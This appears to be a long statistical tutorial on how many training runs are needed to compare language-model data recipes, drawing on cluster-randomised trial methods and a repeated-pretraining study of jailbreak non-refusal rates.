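Many developers will instead have a budget for a fixed number of runs. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) provides a quick check. If the sample size per arm that independent individuals would require, multiplied by the intraclass correlation, exceeds the number of clusters per arm, no cluster size is large enough. The paper applies this to a trial of support workers who encourage breastfeeding, with 20 midwifery teams per arm and a hoped-for rise in breastfeeding from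 40% to 50%. If mothers' outcomes were independent, the trial would need 385 mothers per arm. With an intraclass correlation of 0.005, the product is about 2, below the 20 teams available, and 22 mothers per team are enough. At 0.07, the top of the range in similar trials, the product is 27, so the trial can't reach 80% power for a 10-point rise however many mothers each team enrolls. The smallest rise it could reliably detect is about 12 points.

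For the chatbot at c = 0.5, three runs per arm give at most 34% power to detect a halving of the failure rate, and five runs give at most 52%. With five runs per arm and unlimited outputs, the failure rate would have to fall by about two-thirds for the experiment to have 80% power. These figures also assume the developer already knows c. Estimating it from the same few runs lowers the power further.

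### Does the spread stay the same?

The table assumes that the intervention leaves c unchanged. Rutterford and colleagues consider that reasonable when an intervention's effect is proportional to each cluster's rate. If removing the documents halves the failure rate of every model the recipe could produce, a run that would have had 14 failures per 10,000 has 7 and one that would have had 6 has 3, so the relative spread stays the same.

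Two other assumptions are common in trial planning. Hemming and colleagues' check uses the same intraclass correlation for both arms, which raises the minimum for the chatbot from 10 runs to 12. Rutterford and colleagues also list a formula that uses the same absolute between-cluster variance for both arms. The new arm's standard deviation then stays at 5 per 10,000 while its mean falls to 5 per 10,000, so its c doubles to 1 and the minimum rises to 16 runs. Rutterford and colleagues generally recommend the intraclass correlation for yes-or-no outcomes, but make an exception when the proportion is very small. That exception favors using c here, because the failures are rare.

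An intervention might also work on some runs and not on others, which would increase the relative spread. Challenger and colleagues saw this in simulated trials of mosquito nets. As the nets reduced malaria, the relative spread between villages in the treated arm grew, which lowered the power of trials that had looked large enough at the start. They therefore give each arm its own relative spread. For the chatbot, this means replacing c²(1 + r²) in the formula with c₀² + r²c₁², where c₀ is the old arm's relative spread and c₁ is the new arm's. If c₁ is 0.75 and c₀ stays at 0.5, the minimum is 13 runs per arm. The new arm's spread contributes less to the total because its average failure rate is lower.

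### What happens if the analysis ignores runs

Suppose the developer trains one model per arm, draws 47,000 outputs from each, and analyzes them as independent. Suppose also that the removed documents were harmless, so both models come from effectively the same recipe.

At c = 0.5, the intraclass correlation between outputs of one run is c²p, which is 0.25 × 0.001, or 0.00025. This is far smaller than the 0.1 assumed earlier for prompts from the same family, but each run has 47,000 outputs, so the design effect is 1 + 46,999 × 0.00025, or about 12.8. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* makes the same point about medical trials, where even a low correlation matters once clusters are large, although few medical clusters have 47,000 members.

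A design effect of 12.8 means that the true standard error is √12.8, or about 3.6, times the one the developer calculates. The developer's cutoff of 1.96 calculated standard errors is therefore only about 0.55 true standard errors. If the difference is normally distributed, the two-sided test produces a false positive in about 58% of experiments on harmless documents, instead of the intended 5%.

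| Relative spread, c | Outputs per model | Design effect | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47,000 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 47,000 | 3.9 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 4,700 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 47,000 | 12.8 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 470,000 | 118 | 86% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 48 | 78% |

Even a relative spread of 0.1, with most runs within 10% of the average failure rate, doubles the false-positive rate. At c = 0.5, about half of all pairs of runs from the same recipe would differ by at least 5 failures per 10,000, which is the size of the effect the developer hopes to find.

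Training more runs doesn't lower the false-positive rate if the analysis pools their outputs. With 10 runs per arm and 10,000 outputs per run, a test that treats the 100,000 outputs in each arm as independent has a false-positive rate of 29%. The design effect depends on the number of outputs per run, not the number of runs. The analysis has to compare run averages or include a term for the run.

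Even medical journals publish trials that pool data this way. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reviewed 99 trials and found 14 that reported no method of accounting for clusters. No method is available when each arm has only one cluster. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) objected to a depression trial in Thailand that treated 41 patients at one hospital and compared them with 41 at another. They asked for the study to be relabelled as quasi-experimental. The test's degrees of freedom equal the total number of clusters minus two, which here is zero, so the analysis cannot separate the treatment effect from the difference between the hospitals. A developer with one run per arm has the same problem unless earlier runs of the recipe provide an estimate of c.

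### More than two levels

Most language models go through at least two stages of training. *Pretraining* on a large body of text produces a base model, and *post-training* turns the base model into a chatbot. Each stage adds its own seed noise. If the suspect documents were in the pretraining data, the developer could pretrain B base models per arm and post-train each of them J times with different seeds. The spread then has two components, c_B for pretraining and c_P for post-training, and the variance of an arm's average, divided by the square of its failure rate p, is

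c_B²/B + c_P²/(BJ) + 1/(BJnp)

Each component is divided by the number of times the experiment draws from it. Post-training the same base model again reduces the second and third terms but not the first. Chang and colleagues use a formula of this form to estimate how many models are needed to measure how often jailbreaks succeed under one data recipe. By their estimates, one base model with four post-training seeds gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. They estimate that two base models with one seed each give a standard error of 2.4 points, with half as many post-trained models.

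For the chatbot, suppose that c is 0.5 and that the two stages contribute equally to c². With unlimited outputs, detecting a halving requires one of the following.

| Post-training runs per base model | Base models per arm | Post-training runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 |
| No limit | 5 | No limit |

Pretraining costs far more than post-training for most developers, so the second or third row may well be the cheapest. However much post-training the developer does, they still need at least five base models. If the intervention changes only the post-training data, the developer can use a single base model. The first term then drops out, but the conclusion applies only to that base model.

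Post-training runs are *nested* in base models, because each run belongs to exactly one, but prompts are usually *crossed* with runs, because every model answers the same list. An unlucky choice of prompts therefore affects all runs at once, and the part of this effect that doesn't cancel between the arms sets a second limit on power. If outputs to the same prompt have an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and the intervention halves the failure rate on each prompt, a comparison of average failure rates needs at least 785 prompts to reach 80% power for a claim about prompts in general, however many runs and outputs it has. With 4,700 prompts, the minimum number of runs is 12 instead of 10.

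Runs can also differ in which prompts they fail on, as Chang and colleagues found for separately pretrained models. This interaction between run and prompt is another component of the variance. Adding either runs or prompts reduces it, so it's seldom the component that limits an experiment.

A developer can add further levels of variance in the same way, and the level needed for the broadest claim usually contributes the most. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured how language models' question-answering scores varied. For one model, resampling the test questions gave a standard deviation of 1.2 points on average, and resampling the model's answers gave 0.8. The standard deviation between languages was 12 points. Adding questions in the tested languages would therefore barely improve an estimate of how that model does in other languages.

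### Estimating the components

To estimate c, the developer trains several models with the unchanged recipe, calculates the variance of their measured failure rates, and subtracts the variance expected from sampling error. Statisticians call this the *method of moments*.

Subtracting the sampling variance matters a great deal for rare failures. Suppose four runs show 6, 9, 11 and 14 failures in 10,000 outputs each. The variance of these counts is 11.3. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 10, the average count, which leaves 1.3 for differences between runs and gives a c of 0.12. If the same rates came from 100,000 outputs per run, the variance in failures per 10,000 outputs would still be 11.3, but sampling error would account for only about 1 of it, and c would be 0.32. With 5,000 outputs per run, sampling error would account for about 20, so the estimate of the variance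 between runs would be negative. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but here a zero would mean only that there were too few outputs to detect differences between runs.

With nested levels, the developer estimates the variance components from the lowest level up. The variance between post-trained copies of one base model, minus sampling error, gives the post-training component. The variance between the averages of base models, minus what post-training and sampling contribute to those averages, gives the pretraining component. Crossed prompts complicate the algebra. Messing estimates all the components together using *restricted maximum likelihood*, a method in standard statistical software, then puts the estimates into a variance formula to predict how precise a different design would be.

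Drawing enough outputs makes the sampling error negligible, but the number of runs still limits how precisely c can be estimated. If run rates are normally distributed, the chi-squared distribution gives a range for the true c when the estimate is 0.5. The last column converts each range into the number of runs needed to detect a halving.

| Runs used to estimate c | 95% interval for c | Minimum runs per arm |
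|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 to 1.86 | 4 to 137 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.91 | 5 to 33 |
| 20 | 0.38 to 0.73 | 6 to 21 |
| 50 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 7 to 16 |

The developer can learn almost nothing from four runs about how large the real experiment should be. Even with ten, the plausible sizes span a sixfold range. Skewed failure rates widen these intervals, because a small sample will often miss the rare bad runs that account for much of the variance. In Harrison's simulations, both models also estimated variance components poorly with fewer than five groups, and the problem seemed not to depend on the total number of observations.

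Estimating how much of the variance comes from each level is even harder. Chang and colleagues had 150 models from 75 pretraining runs, and they estimated that the pretraining variance was about 3.1 squared percentage points larger than the post-training variance. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.6 to 6.9, so they don't claim to know which is larger.

*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) studies systems that answer questions by searching the web, and separates the variance between questions from the variance between repeated searches for the same question. With two searches per question, questions accounted for 69.5% of the variance and searches for 16.5%. With five searches for each of the same 48 questions, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%. Yet an earlier set of estimates, also from two searches per question, had predicted the standard errors of three larger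 experiments to within 4%. A simpler forecast that ignored the split and scaled only by the number of questions did about as well. Unreliable estimates of variance components can still give a good forecast for a design close to the one that produced them, but not for a very different one. Results from post-training each base model twice may therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether ten times would be better.

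Underestimating c leaves an experiment with less power than planned. If a pilot gives 0.5 and the true value is 0.91, an experiment with 10 runs per arm has at most 34% power to detect a halving, when the developer expects 80%. Malaria researchers have also often underestimated variation. Challenger and colleagues report that few malaria trials used data to predict how much villages would differ, and that the villages often differed more than researchers had assumed, which left many trials underpowered.

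The simplest way to guard against uncertainty about c is to plan with a value near the top of its plausible range, although this can make the experiment much larger than it needs to be. The developer can also simulate the experiment many times. Each simulation draws a value of c from its plausible range, then a failure rate for every run, then a number of failures for every run, and applies the planned test to the result. The share of simulations with a significant result estimates the power, averaged over the plausible values of c. Simulation also avoids the normal approximation, which is why *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests it for small samples and rare outcomes. Alternatively, the developer can start the experiment and recalculate its size after the first few runs, but Rutterford and colleagues caution that nobody has established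 how many clusters a stable interim estimate requires.

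## Statistical tests when there are only a few runs

The formula for the number of runs uses a cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, which is correct only if the developer knows the standard error. But the developer has to estimate it from the runs, and three to five runs per arm give a poor estimate. If the runs happen to have similar results, the estimated standard error is too small, and a difference due to chance can look significant.

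The *t-test*, the usual test for comparing two averages, uses a higher cutoff when there are fewer runs. The cutoff is 2.78 standard errors with three runs per arm, 2.45 with four and 2.31 with five. A developer who uses 1.96 regardless will get false positives in about 12%, 10% and 9% of experiments respectively, instead of 5%, even if the run rates are normally distributed.

The higher cutoff lowers power. At c = 0.5, three runs per arm would have 34% power to detect a halving if the developer knew c, but a t-test has only about 22%. At c = 0.25, the formula gives three runs per arm for 80% power, but a t-test with that many runs has roughly 65%. Larger experiments lose little power. At c = 0.5, the number of runs needed per arm rises from 10 to 11.

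A small pilot is also a poor guide to how many runs to plan, as the wide intervals for c showed. With three seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, gives an example in which each arm needs 17 runs. A five-run pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the power calculation then gives only 7 runs per arm. The tutorial recommends at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the power calculation gives.

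### The permutation test

A *permutation test* doesn't assume that the results are normally distributed. If removing the documents had no effect, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the runs into the two arms was equally likely. The developer lists all the divisions and calculates the difference between the arms' averages for each. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the observed one.

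In an exact rank test, six runs can be divided into two arms of three in 20 ways. The most extreme result is that every new run beats every old run, and one other division gives an equally large gap in the opposite direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so the test can't reach the 5% level with three runs per arm, however well the intervention works. The minimum falls to 0.029 with four runs per arm (70 divisions) and 0.008 with five (252 divisions). *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used three training seeds per arm. The arms separated completely on every metric, and an exact rank test gave a p-value of 0.10 each time.

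Matching runs in pairs, for instance by seed, makes the limit stricter. The test then flips the sign of each pair's difference, so five pairs allow only 32 arrangements and a minimum p-value of 0.0625. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) planned for five pairs and chose a paired t-test in advance for this reason. The t-test made a significant result possible, but it assumes the differences are normally distributed, which five differences are too few to confirm. The sign-flip test also assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no effect, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that equal averages alone don't guarantee this.

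Permutation tests keep their nominal false-positive rate with any number of runs. The usual standard errors, according to *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals*, are probably biased in medical trials even with seven clusters per arm. But the permutation test's rate is guaranteed only if the intervention changes nothing at all. If removing the documents made runs more variable without changing their average, the test could give too many significant results. When few permutations are possible, Nadaf uses the test to support an effect-size threshold set in advance. With three runs per arm, the test can do little more than that.

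### Eight runs, seven p-values

Suppose each run's failure rate is measured on 100,000 outputs. Four runs of the old recipe have 6, 9, 11 and 14 failures per 10,000 outputs, and four runs of the new recipe have 3, 4, 5 and 8, so the average rate has fallen by half. The table gives two-sided p-values from seven analyses of these data.

| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pool all outputs as if independent | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
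| Bootstrap over runs | 0.004 |
| Compare run averages using the normal distribution | 0.012 |
| t-test on the logarithms of the rates | 0.040 |
| t-test assuming equal variances | 0.047 |
| Welch's t-test | 0.054 |
| Permutation test | 0.057 |

The first analysis doesn't account for runs, and the next two don't account for how poorly four runs estimate the spread. The other four are all defensible, but some give p-values below 0.05 and others above it. The evidence is much the same in all four, so a developer who tries them all and reports the smallest p-value is only picking a favorable number. It's better to choose the test before training starts.

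*Welch's t-test* is a sensible default because it allows the two arms to have different variances, which they will if the intervention lowers every run's rate by the same proportion. Colas and colleagues recommend it but show that it can mislead. In one comparison with five seeds per arm, it gave a p-value of 0.031 even though both arms used the same program. To measure how often this happens, they repeatedly divided 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups. With five runs per group, Welch's test found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time, perhaps because the scores seemed to fall into two clusters.

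A t-test can give small p-values even with three runs. *RealGuard* (2026) trained a safety filter three times at each of three model sizes and compared the scores with a competing filter's. The improvements were only 1 to 2 points, but the scores varied so little between runs that the p-values were about 0.012 after correction for testing three sizes. These tests treat the competitor's score as fixed, although it came from a single model at each size. If the competitor's training runs varied as much as RealGuard's, the standard errors would double and the corrected p-values would rise to just under 0.05.

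Tests on log rates can't directly use runs with no failures, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common fix is to add half a failure to each run's count. This causes little bias when runs have dozens of failures, but with 1,000 outputs per run, the chatbot's old model averages one failure and the new one averages half a failure. Even if all runs of a recipe had the same true rate, the correction would make a real halving look like a drop of about 32%. Untransformed rates avoid this bias, but if every run in the new arm has zero failures, that arm's estimated variance is also zero, which is far too low. The only good remedy is to draw more outputs.

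### Mixed-effects and Bayesian models

A *mixed-effects model*, such as the logit-normal model, analyzes individual outputs and includes a random term for each run. It handles runs with different numbers of outputs efficiently, but standard software often assumes that there are many runs. In simulations with three clusters per arm, *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found false-positive rates of about 8.5% for mixed-effects models, and corrections for small samples brought them close to 5%. The paper also reanalyzed a blood transfusion trial of 936 patients with three clusters per arm. The p-value was below 0.001 when the analysis ignored clusters, 0.01 with an uncorrected mixed-effects model, 0.04 with the correction, and 0.12 with a simple comparison of cluster averages.

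With few runs, the simple comparison may be better. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, simulated trials with 8 to 30 clusters. A t-test on one summary per cluster kept false positives near 5% in almost every scenario. It also had more power than a mixed-effects model when there were few clusters of equal size. A developer can easily make cluster sizes equal by drawing the same number of outputs from every run. But the rarest outcome in the simulations occurred in 10% of people, a hundred times the chatbot's failure rate.

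Rare outcomes make mixed-effects models less reliable. *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature* compared three ways of fitting these models to simulated medical studies. It found that the estimates were poor when either arm had too few events in total, and that a more elaborate fitting method didn't solve the problem. Sometimes the software can't find a solution, as happened in *Estimating relative risks in multicenter studies with a small number of centers* with an eight-center trial where success rates in the control group ranged from 0 to 86%.

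A *Bayesian hierarchical model* has the same two levels, but the developer also supplies a *prior*, a probability distribution for how much runs vary. The prior can come from earlier runs of similar recipes, and it matters most when the experiment has few runs. Suppose the log failure rates of runs have a standard deviation of 0.47, which corresponds to c = 0.5, and there are three runs per arm with plenty of outputs. A t-test's 95% interval for the ratio of the two failure rates would typically extend by a factor of 2.9 in each direction. If the developer knew the standard deviation, the factor would be 2.1.

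The prior may be wrong. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the narrower interval contains the true ratio only about 67% of the time, and three runs per arm are unlikely to reveal the mistake. A wider prior protects against this but also widens the interval. In the multicenter simulations with only four centers, informative priors gave more biased estimates than vague priors but a smaller overall error. With 10 or more centers, the choice of prior hardly mattered. If one arm has no failures, a Bayesian model can still give a finite estimate of the ratio, but that estimate depends heavily on the prior for the intervention's effect.

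### The Multi-Bootstrap

The t-test on run rates treats the prompts as a fixed list. Sellam and colleagues introduced the *Multi-Bootstrap* for claims about new prompts as well as new runs. It works by repeatedly resampling the existing results:

1. Draw as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the same number of test items as in the original test, also with replacement.
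3. Calculate the difference between the arms from the selected runs and items.
4. Repeat many times, and use the spread of these differences as a measure of uncertainty.

If both arms start from the same pretrained models, each draw uses the same starting models for both arms. Otherwise, each draw selects runs separately for each arm. Either way, the test items are the same in both arms.

The case study measured gender bias in models that decide whom a pronoun refers to. It compared pretraining from scratch on text with swapped pronouns against a short period of extra training on such text, using 25 pretraining seeds per arm and test sentences about 60 occupations. Pretraining from scratch lowered the bias score by 0.064 more than the extra training did, with a p-value of 0.132 when both seeds and test items were resampled. Resampling only one of them would have overstated the evidence, since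 the p-value was 0.005 for seeds alone and 0.053 for test items alone.

Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works when there are many seeds and many items, but the proof doesn't cover an experiment with three runs. With three runs, one draw in nine selects the same run three times. The standard deviation of the resampled averages is also too small, by a factor of √(2/3), and the method doesn't raise its cutoff to allow for the small number of runs, as a t-test does. By a rough calculation, the false-positive rate is 18% with three runs per arm and 12% with five. Colas and colleagues measured about 10% for an ordinary bootstrap with five runs, and advise against using one with fewer than 20.

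Later work suggests that even 20 runs may not be enough. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran each of eight reinforcement learning algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 tasks. This gave them nearly exact averages, which they used to check bootstrap intervals. The intervals became reliable at between 10 and 100 runs per algorithm and task, depending on how the analysis weighted the tasks. These intervals had to cover many comparisons at once, so a single comparison between two recipes may need fewer runs.

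Resampling can't produce a kind of result that didn't occur in the experiment. If no run in the new arm had a failure, none of the resampled runs will either, and every bootstrap estimate of the new failure rate will be exactly zero.

### When the failure appears in only some runs

When the failure rates of a recipe's runs form two clusters, the developer may prefer to classify each run as good or bad and compare recipes by their share of bad runs. This requires few outputs per run. In the earlier example, nine runs had 2 failures per 10,000 outputs and the tenth had 82. With 2,000 outputs per run, the good runs would average 0.4 failures and the bad one about 16, so a threshold of five failures would misclassify hardly any runs. The developer should fix the threshold before looking at the results.

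The number of runs is a much bigger problem. If 30% of runs are bad, the chance that nine runs are all good is 0.7⁹, or 4%, so it takes nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. Eight good runs don't rule out a high rate of bad ones. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calculates that zero successes in eight runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 37%.

If 30% of runs are bad in the old arm and 10% in the new arm, the formula for two proportions gives about 60 runs per arm. *Fisher's exact test*, the usual choice for small counts, requires about 70. Ten runs per arm are too few even if the intervention prevents every bad run. Fisher's test would then require at least five bad runs in the old arm to reach the 5% level, and the probability of that is only 15% when 30% of runs are bad.

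### Exaggerated and reversed effects

An experiment with low power exaggerates effects and sometimes gets their direction wrong. Suppose the developer trains three runs per arm, c is 0.5, and sampling error is negligible. For simplicity, assume also that the developer knows c and that the difference between averages is normally distributed. If the true failure rate halves, from 10 to 5 per 10,000, the standard error of the difference is 3.2. The observed drop must exceed 1.96 times that, or 6.3, to be significant. Every significant drop therefore overstates the true drop of 5, and significant drops average about 8.5.

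| True drop in failure rate | Power | Average exaggeration | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 1.7 times | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 8% | 4.4 times | 7% |
| 10% | 6% | 9 times | 23% |

If the true drop is 10%, a significant result exaggerates the effect ninefold on average, and almost a quarter of significant results would lead the developer to conclude that removing the documents made the chatbot worse.

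Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call exaggerated significant estimates Type M errors, for magnitude, and significant estimates with the wrong sign Type S errors. They find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs when it is below about 10%. At 80% power, significant estimates are only 12% too large on average. They insist that the assumed true effect come from outside the experiment, because the experiment's own estimate may already be exaggerated. Card and colleagues note that a simulation that estimates power can also count both kinds of error.

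Lakens (2025) disputes the value of these calculations in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. He argues that the Type S error is incoherent because it merely removes the possibility that the effect is exactly zero, and he would rather teach researchers about the smallest observed effect that could be significant. Gelman replied that he designed the calculations for results that people select because they are significant, though he rarely selects results this way in his own work. For the chatbot, the smallest significant drop is 6.3 per 10,000, so under either approach a developer who thinks a drop of 5 is realistic knows in advance that any significant estimate will be too high.

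### When the difference is not significant

Suppose instead that three runs of each recipe average 10 failures per 10,000, with a standard deviation of 5 in each arm. The 95% interval for the difference extends from a drop of about 11 per 10,000 to a rise of about 11, so removing the documents could have had no effect, eliminated the failure, or doubled its rate.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) shows how little a non-significant result from three pairs of runs can rule out. For each of its six comparisons, it reports the smallest effect that a one-sided test would detect with 80% power. These effects ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 percentage points, and from 19 to 90 points after correction for multiple comparisons. Treating the three seeds' 384 paired task results as independent would have given only 7.0 points.

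An *equivalence test* can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no experiment can show that it is exactly zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the most common version. The developer chooses the smallest increase and the smallest decrease that would matter, then runs a one-sided test against each limit to see whether the data rule out effects beyond it. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the two recipes count as equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between the limits. Two recipes can count as equivalent and still differ significantly, if the experiment is large enough to detect a difference that doesn't matter.

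The number of runs needed depends largely on the choice of limits. Drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Applying that standard to the chatbot's failure rates at c = 0.5 would take about 77 runs per arm for 80% power, even if the recipes were identical. Ruling out only a halving or a doubling would take about 9 per arm. A developer who only wants to know whether the document filter is useful can test the lower limit alone, which takes fewer runs.

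Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers with no better basis for setting equivalence limits use the smallest effect their experiment can reliably detect. This is a poor rule when there are only a few runs. With three runs per arm at c = 0.5, the limits would be a 77% drop and a fourfold rise, and any effect between those limits would count as too small to matter.

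## Variance measured by repeating pretraining

Most of the examples so far have assumed a relative spread, c, of 0.5. Measuring c for pretraining is expensive because it takes several complete pretraining runs of the same recipe, so few researchers have done it. Chang and colleagues know of no earlier study that repeated pretraining and then gave every run the same training to refuse harmful requests. Their study is therefore the closest evidence available to the chatbot's developer, although the failure they measured is far more common than the chatbot's.

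### How much of the variance is chance

Most of the pretraining had already been done for DataDecide, a public collection of models from the research institute Ai2. It includes billion-parameter models trained on 25 *data recipes*, versions of a pretraining corpus that differ in source, filtering and mixing. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different seeds. Chang and colleagues put each of these 75 base models through the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's non-refusal rate is the share of its responses that a judge model did not label as refusals.

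The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% by the judge's labels. Two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand and found that the judge had counted many refusals as compliance. Correcting for this lowered the average to 27.8%. Both averages are hundreds of times the chatbot's rate of 1 in 1,000.

On the corrected rates, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%), and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). About half of the variance therefore came from chance in training. The intervals are very wide, though, so the study can't establish whether the data recipe or the pretraining run matters more.

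One unusual data recipe is partly responsible. Its models had an average non-refusal rate of 66.4% by the judge's labels, while the next highest average was 57.6%. That recipe accounts for half of the squared variation between the 25 averages. By a rough calculation, leaving it out would cut the data's share of the variance to about 30%.

The shares also change with the judge and the prompts, as these uncorrected figures show.

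| Prompts | Judge | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | WildGuard (main judge) | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Jailbreaks | Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plain harmful requests | WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests | WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

With the second judge, the pretraining run accounts for twice as much variance as the data. A developer who compared data sets with that judge would need more pretraining runs to detect the same differences.

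### Sixteen runs for a typical difference

Standard deviations are more useful than shares of variance for planning an experiment. Based on the main judge's labels, the standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points between data recipes, 2.7 between pretraining runs of one data recipe, and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Each model had given about 64,000 responses, so sampling error added only 0.15 points and more responses would have made almost no difference.

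Together, the pretraining and post-training components give a standard error of 3.44 points (interval 2.96 to 3.88) when one model represents its data recipe. That is about as large as the typical difference between data recipes, which is why comparisons of single models reversed the order of two recipes 23.4% of the time. These comparisons gave the wrong order 45% of the time when the recipes' averages were less than a point apart, and less than 1% of the time when they were 8 or more points apart. Using three base models per recipe, each post-trained once, reduces the standard error to 1.99 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take 12 base models.

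Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference of 3.5 points between two data recipes. With K pretraining runs per recipe, each post-trained once, the standard error of the difference is 3.44 × √(2/K). For 80% power, 3.5 has to equal 2.80 of these standard errors, so

K = 2 × 2.80² × 3.44² / 3.5² ≈ 15.2

The developer needs 16 pretraining runs per data recipe, or 17 with a t-test. The two ends of the interval for the standard error give 12 and 20 runs. With three pretraining runs and two post-training seeds per recipe, as in the study, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 7 points, even if the developer knows the variances.

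Seed noise in this study is a serious problem for ranking similar data sets, but not for detecting a halving of the non-refusal rate. A difference of 3.5 points is only 7% of the average rate. Halving the rate would lower it by 26 points, nearly eight times the standard error of a single model, and two runs per recipe would usually be enough to detect a drop that large.

### Repeating a seed does not repeat the run

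If the seed determined how a run turned out, a developer could remove much of the noise by using the same seeds in both arms. Chang and colleagues' two same-seed reruns, described earlier, test whether it does, because they had the same starting weights and data order as the original run.

To compare two models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates on individual prompts and corrected it for sampling error. A correlation of 1 means that the two models have the same non-refusal rate on every prompt, apart from a possible overall shift.

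| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.985 |
| The pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.814 |

Reusing the seed closed only about a sixth of the gap between separate runs and copies of one run. In shorter tests, the weights of same-seed runs differed after the first training step, presumably because of rounding on the graphics processors. By the end of full pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. The two reruns used the same hardware and still had a correlation of only 0.851 with each other, so the move to new hardware doesn't explain the differences. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order had no detectable effect.

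Matching pretraining seeds across arms is therefore unlikely to cancel much noise. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it compared which prompts the models failed to refuse, not their average non-refusal rates. Those averages could still be closer together for reruns with the same seed than for runs with different seeds.

Post-training was far more repeatable than pretraining. Chang and colleagues post-trained 12 models again with the same base models and seeds, changing only how they divided the work among processors. The correlation between old and new versions was 0.9999, and no model's average non-refusal rate changed by more than a percentage point.

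Differences between runs can also bias a test built from prompts that broke an earlier model. Chang and colleagues used half of one model's responses to select the tenth of prompts on which it failed most often, then measured its failure rate on the other half so that chance failures in the first half would not inflate the rate. A model from another pretraining run on the same data failed on those prompts about 7% less often, while a second post-trained copy from the first model's run failed only 0.6% less often. A developer who selected prompts this way and tested an intervention in a new pretraining run would therefore see a drop of about 7% even if the intervention did nothing. For a rare failure, the drop could be much larger if the few prompts that cause it differ from run to run. Choosing the prompts without using either arm's results avoids this bias.

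### Are benchmark scores steadier?

Developers may be used to seeing ordinary benchmark scores change little when they repeat a run. In the same DataDecide runs, the average score on ten standard benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.58 points across pretraining seeds, but the non-refusal rate had one of 2.7 points.

Some of that steadiness comes from averaging ten benchmarks. If seed noise were independent across them, the standard deviation for a typical benchmark would be about 1.8 points, much closer to the safety result. The benchmark scores also come from the base models, before any safety training. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that safety behavior is inherently less stable than any single skill.

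Individual benchmarks vary more. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. Each model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. By the end of training, the standard deviation across the ten models was below 1 point on most benchmarks. It ranged from 0.12 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, to 2.04 points on COPA, which has 100. The second highest was 1.75 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Much of the spread on COPA and HumanEval is probably due to their small size.

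Madaan and colleagues' models solved only 4.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics questions, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points across seeds. That standard deviation is 13% of the mean, compared with 0.2% for HellaSwag. The larger relative spread on this uncommon outcome may have nothing to do with training, because sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.55 points if each model had an independent 4.1% chance of solving each question.

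They also found that scores based on the probability a model gives to an answer vary less, relative to their average, than counts of right answers. For ARC-C, a set of science questions, the ratio of the average to the standard deviation was 46 for counts of right answers and 382 for the probability-based score. But this ratio can make a measure look better than it is. The average probability was 0.27 on a test where guessing gives about 0.25, so most of that average does not reflect skill. To be useful for comparing training recipes, a score also has to change when the training does.

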